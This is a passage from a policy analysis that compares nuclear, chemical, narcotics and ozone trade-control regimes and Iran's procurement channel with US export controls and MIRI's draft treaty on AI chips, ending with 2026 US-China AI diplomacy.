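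The treaty does not list the equipment, so exporting countries formed the Zangger Committee to do that. The committee agreed on its first rules in August 1974, according to texts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Exporters therefore spent four years without an agreed list. The committee also decided that its rules would not bind its members.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporters responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group says its guidelines cover inspections, physical protection and resale. Since 1992 a buyer has normally had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material, not just what it imports. When a member refuses to sell a dual-use item, it tells the others, who should consult it before approving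 essentially the same sale. This makes it harder for a refused buyer to find another supplier.

The guidelines are voluntary, and members have ignored them. Russia delivered reactor fuel to India even though 32 of 34 members had said at a meeting in December 2000 that the planned sale would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments.

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to exempt India from its rule that buyers must accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India had not joined the NPT, but it promised to separate its civilian and military sites, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its pause in nuclear testing. It later put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. Supporters could say that inspectors gained access to reactors they would not otherwise have seen. Critics objected that India had obtained the main benefit of NPT membership without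 giving up its weapons. The group still refuses to admit India or Pakistan because they are outside the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Nuclear controls continue after a transfer is approved. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. Exporters can approve a sale more easily when someone will keep checking the goods afterwards.

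### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use in large quantities to make plastics.

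Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not send them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at least 30 days before the transfer. The transfer does not need the OPCW's approval, but the OPCW receives two accounts of the shipment and can compare them.

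The Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day notice period was too long for transfers of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts to test shellfish. In 1999 members changed the rule so that governments could give notice at the time of the transfer if it was for medical or diagnostic use and no more than 5 milligrams.

The rules for the other schedules depend more on whether the buyer's country has joined. The treaty has banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since April 2000. Members can still export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member if its government provides an end-use certificate. In the certificate, the government names the final users, states the quantity and purpose, and promises that nobody will make weapons with the chemicals or send them to another country. Members later exempted weak mixtures and retail consumer goods from these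 trade rules. MIRI's draft would need a similar exemption for phones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so its bans on trade with non-members now affect very few countries. But the OPCW, which administers the convention, has repeatedly found that exporting and importing governments declare different quantities for the same trade, partly because they collect the figures differently. Frequent mismatches make a real diversion harder to notice.

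Some dangerous chemicals are not on the convention's schedules, so its trade rules do not cover them. One is isopropanol, a common solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. Between 2014 and 2016, Belgian companies shipped 168 tonnes of it to Syria without the licence that European law required, and a Belgian court convicted them in 2019.

### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran could import nuclear goods and dual-use items, such as certain machine tools, only through a procurement channel. Its Procurement Working Group consisted of Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European External Action Service's *JCPOA Annex IV* sets out most of the procedure.

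1. The exporting country's government submitted a proposal to the Security Council, which forwarded it to the working group. Companies could not apply themselves.
2. Each of the seven countries had 20 working days to approve or reject the proposal. Any of them could extend this by 10 days.
3. If nobody had objected after 30 working days, the group recommended approval.
4. If somebody had objected, any two members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants. It had 10 working days to approve the sale by consensus. Otherwise the recommendation was to refuse.
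5. The recommendation took effect after another five working days unless the Council passed a resolution to reject it, under the procedure of the UN Security Council (2016).

One country could therefore block a sale at the working group stage. Reversing the group's recommendation was much harder, because any permanent member of the Council could veto a resolution to reject it.

A proposal had to describe the item and identify the exporter, the importer and the place of use. It also needed an end-use certificate from Iran's nuclear agency or its industry ministry. An incomplete proposal would probably fail, but the exporting government could correct and resubmit it, according to the Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017). After delivery, Iran had to let the IAEA see where it was using nuclear items and let the exporting country check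 dual-use items. Some goods for ordinary power reactors needed only a notification.

*Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) records that by December 2024 the channel had processed 52 proposals from five countries, including some outside the deal. The Council approved 37 and refused 5, and the exporting governments withdrew the other 10. Decisions took 50 calendar days on average. Members had 35 working days, or 49 calendar days, so they seem to have used nearly all the time available.

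### Why few sellers used the channel

The Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel had received only 37 requests by June 2018, after about two and a half years, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*. Many officials had expected far more. The paper found that banks were reluctant to finance the sales and that some companies may not have known the channel existed. About two-thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel*.

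Behzad Saberi, Iran's representative in the working group, also pointed to weak demand. He said at a Vienna meeting that Iranian companies had learned during years of sanctions to make restricted goods themselves or redesign their production lines to avoid using them (VCDNP, *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, 2017).

Some buyers also bypassed the channel. The United Arab Emirates reported seizing four shipments of dual-use goods bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. Iranian officials said that exporting countries were responsible for seeking approval. The Washington Institute replied that Iran could have refused goods that arrived without approval. Low use of the channel therefore does not show that Iran was importing little, and the approval rate covers only sellers who chose to apply.

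The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, so a seller with the Council's approval could still face American penalties. The channel received only 15 more proposals by June 2021 and none from then until late 2024. The working group had still met 99 times by May 2025, almost twice the number of proposals it had received, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

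### How the channel ended

The Iran nuclear deal was meant to prevent any permanent member of the UN Security Council from protecting Iran with a veto. If a participant formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted, so, according to the UN Secretariat, they returned on 27 September.

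Snapback removed the veto from the decision, but China, Russia and Iran called the move invalid. They argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves, and that the arrangement expired on 18 October anyway, as the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) recounts. In June 2026 the Council's permanent members still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

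By then Iran had almost 50 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Import approvals could not prevent this, because Iran could build centrifuges and enrich uranium itself. Controls on shipments would have the same weakness in a country with its own chip industry.

A smaller dispute shows why a rule about silence needs careful wording. In August 2019 Russia asked the Council to approve an export under separate rules on missile-related goods. Three members asked the Council to deny the request, and the official in charge treated it as refused, according to *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019). Russia maintained that the export had been approved because nobody had formally objected by the deadline. It was still asking for a correction in June 2021, according to *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021).

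### Narcotic drugs

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires two permits for each shipment of medicines such as morphine. For example, a hospital supplier in Kenya that orders 10 kilograms of morphine from a British manufacturer would need both permits to be in place for that shipment.

1. The Kenyan government checks the buyer and issues an import certificate that names the drug, the quantity and both companies.
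2. The British government sees the certificate and issues an export authorisation for that shipment.
3. One copy of the authorisation travels with the morphine and another goes to the Kenyan government.
4. When the morphine arrives, Kenyan officials write the quantity received on the authorisation and return it.

If the returned authorisation records 9 kilograms, both governments know that 1 kilogram is missing. If Kenyan officials never return it, British officials know which shipment to ask about.

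The convention also limits yearly totals. Each government estimates how much of each drug its country will need and sends the figures to the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 experts. Exporting governments must not let shipments exceed the importing country's total. A government can raise its estimate during the year if it explains why. If a country sends no estimate, the Board sets one for it, even if the country has not joined the convention, so non-members can still import medicines up to a limit.

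The Board's annual reports have generally found that little of the legal international trade in narcotic drugs reaches the illegal market. But illegal producers have other sources, and the permits do not control what happens after the drugs arrive. The permits did not prevent the opioid crisis in the United States, where doctors prescribed huge quantities of legally made painkillers.

In a report for 2015, the Board estimated that about 5.5 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population, had little or no access to opioid pain relief. Poverty and a shortage of trained doctors caused much of this, but the Board also cited burdensome regulation and fear of addiction. A low rate of diversion is therefore not enough to call a control system successful.

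### Ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was meant to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that damage the ozone layer. Factories used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols and foam. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

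The bans gave governments a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. A country that stayed out would lose foreign supplies of CFCs, and its manufacturers could lose customers abroad. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. A non-member could avoid the bans if the members found that it met the same limits and reported its data. This mattered for places that could not join, such as Taiwan, which is not a UN member and followed the protocol's limits to protect its trade.

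The effect of the bans is hard to separate from the effect of funding. In 1990 members created a fund to help developing countries replace CFCs, and it has since provided over $4 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries had agreed to pay. All 198 possible members have now joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to require import and export licences only in 1997, after a black market in CFCs had appeared. Rich countries had stopped making most CFCs by 1996, but developing countries could continue until 2010. Smugglers shipped newly made CFCs to rich countries and labelled them as recycled CFCs, which were legal to import. The UN Environment Programme estimated the illegal trade at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes in 2006. If a treaty controlled used AI chips less strictly than new ones,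 smugglers could similarly label new chips as used.

Scientists discovered one large violation of the Montreal Protocol by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production. A year later, researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

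### How closely these goods resemble AI chips

| Goods | Volume of trade | How quickly they age | Makers | Detection | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Few, large orders | Decades | Few | Radiation helps | About a tenth of the world's electricity |
| Chemicals | From milligrams to bulk cargoes | Mostly slowly | Thousands of plants | Inspectors can take samples | Very high for Schedule 3 |
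| Iran's imports | About 15 proposals a year at first | Years to decades | Many | Hard outside the channel | Ordinary industry |
| Narcotic drugs | Many thousands of shipments | A few years | Few legal makers, many illegal ones | Easy to hide, easy to test | Pain relief |
| CFCs | About a million tonnes a year in the 1980s | Decades in equipment | Few large companies | Measurable in the air | High until substitutes arrived |
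| AI chips | Perhaps 30,000 approvals a year under MIRI's draft | About four years of frontier use | Nearly all through TSMC | Large sites only | High, with no close substitute |

The Iranian channel's decision process is the closest to the one in MIRI's draft, but its volume of transfers is the furthest from what the draft would involve. If 30,000 transfers a year each took 50 days, about 4,100 would be waiting at any time. A batch of chips that needed three approvals would wait 150 days, or roughly a tenth of the time developers use a chip to train frontier models. A 50-day wait matters less to a factory buying a machine tool that will run for 20 years.

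Treaties can handle more transactions when an international body does not have to decide each one. Under a separate 1988 treaty on the ingredients of illegal drugs, governments send each other more than 30,000 advance notices of shipments a year through a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board. The importing government can object to a shipment, but the Board does not vote on each one. MIRI's draft could produce about the same volume of transactions.

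Fast-changing technology causes problems for control lists as well as deliveries. New versions of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists appeared in April 2026 and included decisions made as early as 2023 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The lists for Iran's channel fell further out of date. In November 2019 an official proposed that the Security Council adopt the latest versions, but one member put the proposal on hold a week later. Five years later the Council's reports still referred to the old versions. Centrifuge parts change slowly enough for such a delay to do limited harm, but Nvidia would have released several generations of chips in that time.

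Advanced AI chips have few makers and can't be produced in a small workshop. By contrast, an illegal drug producer can start with a field of poppies, and many factories make the capacitors and machine tools that Iran wanted. Production limits are therefore more promising for chips than for most of the other goods, as long as the few countries with chip factories take part.

Scientists traced CFC emissions to eastern China, but hidden chips emit nothing comparable, so nobody can tell from outside measurements that the world has more chips than governments declare. Once an inspector finds a chip, however, it is easier to identify than a gram of morphine because each chip can carry a unique key.

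The Montreal Protocol is a weak guide to what a ban on AI development would cost. Companies such as DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could sell substitutes and even profit from the change. A developer that cannot get AI chips has no equally good substitute. Chips are more like opioids, because a treaty has to limit dangerous uses without depriving legitimate buyers.

### Features that worked in more than one system

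Both the drug and chemical treaties require information from the exporting and importing countries. The drug system works better because governments can match permits for individual shipments, while most chemical declarations only let them compare yearly totals. Iran's procurement channel required exporting countries to apply for approval, and goods reached Iran without it. For chips, the importing government could reject any shipment that arrived without a matching permit.

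Trade limits also encouraged countries to accept rules, especially when non-members could qualify for trade without joining. The Montreal Protocol let non-members trade if they met its limits, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in return for inspections. The Montreal approach is safer to copy because non-members must meet the same limits as members. India kept its weapons programme under its exception, and other countries could see that a large enough market might win them an exception too.

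Several systems had a faster route for small or routine transfers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention made exceptions for saxitoxin and consumer goods, and the Iran nuclear deal's procurement channel required only notification for some reactor equipment. These exceptions let officials spend their time on larger risks. An exemption for chips would need to be based on each buyer's yearly total, so that nobody could qualify by splitting up a large order.

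The systems that handle the most trade leave individual decisions to national officials and use international rules to limit the total. The Single Convention sets this limit through yearly estimates, and the Montreal Protocol through national limits on production and consumption. A similar limit for AI chips would be harder to set. A health ministry can estimate how much morphine its patients need, but almost any country could use more computing power.

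## National licensing and treaty approval compared

The United States has the most developed national controls on AI chips, and MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for international approval. The table compares them as of December 2026.

| | US national controls | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the computing power of China and other rivals | Stop every country from building superintelligence |
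| Who decides | BIS, with three other departments | The Technical Body, but the US and China can each veto |
| Default answer | Depends on the buyer: no licence needed, case-by-case review or presumption of denial | Approval for AI chips going to Parties, denial for non-Parties, consensus for equipment |
| Transfers inside a country | Covered abroad, but not in the United States | Covered in every Party |
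| Duties on the exporting powers | No limit on their own chips | The same tracking, inspections and training limits as other Parties |
| Who gets the data | BIS and other US agencies | The Technical Body, while the US and China also gather their own |
| Outsiders | Embargoed countries mostly refused, with case-by-case review of some H200 sales to China | Presumption of denial, and possibly sanctions |
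| Penalties | Fines, prison, loss of access to American goods | Sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes |
| Changing course | BIS can issue a new rule without notice | Amendments need US-Chinese consensus, and leaving takes 12 months' notice |

Most of these differences follow from the two systems' purposes.

### From keeping a lead to enforcing a limit

A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can succeed even if its controls fail to stop some smuggling. If American companies had 10 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies had 1 million, smuggling another 200,000 into China would cut the American advantage from 10 to 1 to about 8 to 1. American companies could restore the original ratio by buying 2 million more. Under a treaty limit, those purchases would not help, because inspectors would have 2 million more chips to watch and the 200,000 would still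 be missing.

BIS's cap on H200 sales is designed to preserve the American lead by letting China's allowance grow only as American customers buy more. A treaty would instead set a limit for every country. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times that amount for its R1 model, and that OpenAI used about five times as much for gpt-oss-120B. Chinese and American companies would both have to stop training models on that scale.

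The supervision would fall mainly on American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power. US export controls do not require these companies to tell even their own government where their chips in the United States are. The draft treaty would require them to report their large clusters to an international agency and let its inspectors in.

Under a treaty, China would go from being the main target of the controls to sharing control of the Executive Council, where it could veto a shipment of H200s to Malaysia. In return, it would have to open SMIC's factories and Huawei's data centres to inspectors. A country has little reason to accept inspections while it is the target of other countries' controls, so a limit that covers Chinese-made chips probably needs China's consent.

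### Sales that never cross a border

Export controls generally don't apply to a sale within the exporting country. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but did not list Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, used the servers.

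Selling a chip to a company in California is not an export, even if the company has a Chinese parent. BIS could have reviewed the servers when they left the country, but exporters then needed no licence to send them to most South-East Asian buyers. The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by requiring licences for exports to some of those countries and to data centres that serve Chinese companies. MIRI's draft would have required the Technical Body's approval for both the sale of the chips to Aivres and the shipments abroad.

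This wider coverage would also create a lot of routine work. The agency would have to approve deliveries that almost nobody suspects will lead to diversion, such as Dell's to Microsoft in Virginia.

### The case for national controls

A national government can put export controls into effect within days. BIS issued its first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022, and all of them had taken effect by 21 October. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, five years after governments finished negotiating it. Nvidia typically releases two or three new generations of chips in that time.

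National controls also use existing institutions. The United States already has licensing officers, customs inspectors, and courts that can imprison smugglers. The Technical Body would have to recruit its own inspectors and then rely on member governments to punish companies.

Foreign governments cannot veto BIS's decisions. When BIS extended its licence requirement to five more countries in November 2026, Chinese officials could threaten countermeasures but not block the rule. The United States can also use licences to bargain with buyers' governments, because they want to keep their supply of chips.

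A lead could also give careful developers time to make a risky model safer without being overtaken. But Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That might be enough time to fix a known fault, but probably not to solve a basic research problem. The gap in hardware is much larger. Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in chips. Smuggling, chip rental and more efficient training methods help explain why the gap in AI models is smaller.

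### Where national controls fall short

Controls that a government can impose quickly are also easy to withdraw, as Washington's reversals on the H20 chip showed. Governments can also trade away security controls for unrelated concessions, as the United States and China did when they suspended some of their controls under the trade truce. Ng (2026) reports that Trump and Xi extended the truce to 10 January 2027 at their earlier meetings in 2026 (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

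Gaps between allies' rules also weaken the controls. The United States can threaten its allies with penalties, as the MATCH Act would, but this strains the alliances it needs to enforce the controls.

The Chinese government has almost no reason to help enforce controls aimed at China, so the hardest part of smuggling chips there is getting them past American and South-East Asian officials.

### The case for a treaty

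If China were bound by the same limit, its officials would also have a reason to look for smuggled chips. Suppose American and Chinese officials each independently found a quarter of them. Together they would find about 44% (1 − 0.75²). If fines were twice the value of the goods, a smuggler of $100 million of chips would face average fines of $87.5 million, up from $50 million if only one government were looking. The smuggler would lose money at the lower resale price described earlier and make only a small profit at the higher one.

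A treaty would also replace many estimates with counts. For example, outsiders can now only estimate how many AI chips Huawei makes, but with inspectors at SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT, other governments could compare Huawei's reported output with deliveries of processors and memory. China would get equally detailed information about American chips, which could make it more willing to share its own.

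Joining the treaty would also bring rewards. MIRI's draft would give a country that accepted inspections a presumption of approval for AI chips, whereas under the American system Malaysia can cooperate fully and still face a licence requirement because smugglers have used its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also offer security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions where rewards were not enough. They estimate that without global enforcement, an agreement between the United States and China would probably hold for only a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up, which is why reluctant countries matter.

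### Deadlock and spying

In a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, the United States or China could use its veto to pressure the other, and nobody outside the Council could overrule it. Chipmaking equipment would be affected first, because each sale needs the consent of both countries, while shipments of AI chips would go ahead unless one of them objected. Existing factories could keep running, so a deadlock would mainly stop them from expanding. That might suit people who want AI development to slow down, but it would hurt a company like Samsung that had already started building a factory.

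Inspections could also help spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips at first. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Data centres could search inspectors and keep them away from the computers that store the model, but inspectors would still learn about the building's layout and security. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that inspectors need to visit less often.

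### Giving up the American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their proposed agreement. President Trump has given the possible loss of that lead as a reason not to govern AI jointly with China. On 29 September he said that the United States was ahead of every other country, including China, and that he wanted it to stay ahead, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

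The lead would not disappear immediately. The draft would preserve access to safe, current AI applications, and American companies would still own most of the chips. But they would lose the chance to build much stronger models before Chinese companies do.

The value of that chance depends mainly on how dangerous the stronger models would be. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If this is right, winning the race could be as disastrous for Americans as losing it. Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", KSL reports. Someone who agrees with him would find hardly any verification system good enough to justify giving up the lead. Better chip tracking cannot settle that disagreement, though it could persuade people who accept the danger but doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty.

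### Trusting Chinese declarations

American officials would have good reason to doubt a Chinese list of data centres. China has an interest in hiding its chipmaking progress, might be able to conceal a large site, and could block a challenge inspection on its own soil under the draft. China would likewise doubt American declarations, especially since its regulators already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain back doors.

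The United States doesn't know how many chips China has now. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. A treaty with inspections would probably reduce this uncertainty, even if inspectors could not find every site.

However, the remaining uncertainty would matter more under a treaty. If China secretly has 100,000 more chips than Washington thinks, American companies can still train larger models under national licensing, but a treaty would stop them. Washington would therefore need better evidence than it has now before agreeing to a limit. Access to chip factories would help, because hiding every stage of production is harder than leaving a finished data centre off a list.

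### Can national controls lead to a treaty?

Negotiators could reuse much of what national governments have built. MIRI's draft uses BIS's formula for total processing performance (TPP) to define an H100-equivalent. BIS has staff who can classify chips and trace a buyer's owners, and the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep records of exported chips. Scher and colleagues also describe stages between current policy and their full agreement, so governments could adopt it gradually.

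American controls are designed to track exported chips. The Chip Security Act would not create a record of chips that stay in the United States, and a chip could pass its location check just by being far enough from China. A treaty would need a count of every country's chips. If the US government wanted to prepare for a treaty, it could start by registering the chips in American data centres.

Refusing sales may make a treaty harder to reach. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators argue more American controls will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, each with at most about half the performance of an H100. That would be equivalent to up to 750,000 H100s, none of them on a foreign government's register. The controls have also become a diplomatic grievance. Chow reports that in July 2026 the Chinese embassy in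 Washington called on the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

Controls could still lead China to negotiate if it wanted the chips badly enough. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that licensed chips were still not moving to China in September. Chinese companies want American chips enough to smuggle and rent them on a large scale, but their government has repeatedly discouraged or blocked lawful purchases. An offer of more H200s may therefore be worth less to Beijing than Washington expects. Access to EUV machines would be much more tempting, but offering it would also be riskier because China could keep the machines if the treaty collapsed.

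American nuclear policy shows how national controls can give way to an international system. In 1946 Congress largely banned sharing nuclear technology with other countries. The United States also proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952. From 1953 the United States offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards, which led to the IAEA in 1957 and later to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time of the treaty, secrecy had failed to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and both superpowers wanted to prevent more from doing so.

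The effect of national controls on a later treaty depends on which parts governments keep. Better records and inspections would be useful under either national licensing or a treaty. License refusals and sudden reversals give China reasons to build its own supply chain and to doubt American promises.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

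The planned agenda for September was mostly about AI models. Pao lists AI-directed cyberattacks, a proposal for US and Chinese AI companies to share threat information, and US concerns that Chinese firms were copying American models. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

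At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could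 help prevent disputes from escalating.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### How far each government wants to go

The Trump administration has ruled out turning these talks into joint control. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Just before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

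Chinese officials take a different position in public. China's government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. It also reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged the United States and China to coordinate on keeping AI under human control.

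Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same summit, warning that it could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But he told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", without discussing what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism. Ng reports that chip controls also remained in dispute. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

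### Joint approval of chip sales

No government appears to have proposed joint approval of chip sales. The published US and Chinese announcements from September provide for an exchange of views and warnings about incidents, but not for shared decisions about who may buy chips. In July, the Chinese embassy asked Washington to stop blocking Chinese companies, which would mean easing the controls rather than administering them jointly.

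Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by KSL, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. But people can support slowing AI without wanting China to have a veto over American sales, and an incident channel is a much smaller step than either.

### Countries that buy the chips

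Countries that import AI chips have mostly bargained for access. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. India and Israel had objected to their place in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier. That these governments wanted better terms from Washington does not show that they want an international agency to approve sales.

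At the July conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A country with two possible suppliers has more bargaining power, although Chinese companies have few advanced chips to export.

In November, APEC members reached a consensus on safe AI use, according to Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired their talks (Stan, 2026). The new American licence requirement for four APEC members, Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, took effect on 19 November, the last day of the APEC leaders' meeting.

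Malaysia might do better under a treaty, because a presumption of approval would replace case-by-case review and apply regardless of the nationality of the buyer's parent company. The United Arab Emirates has less to gain, since G42 already has permission to buy large numbers of chips and a treaty would limit what G42 could train on them. Both countries would have to accept vetoes by the United States and China, and would probably not have a seat on the Executive Council.
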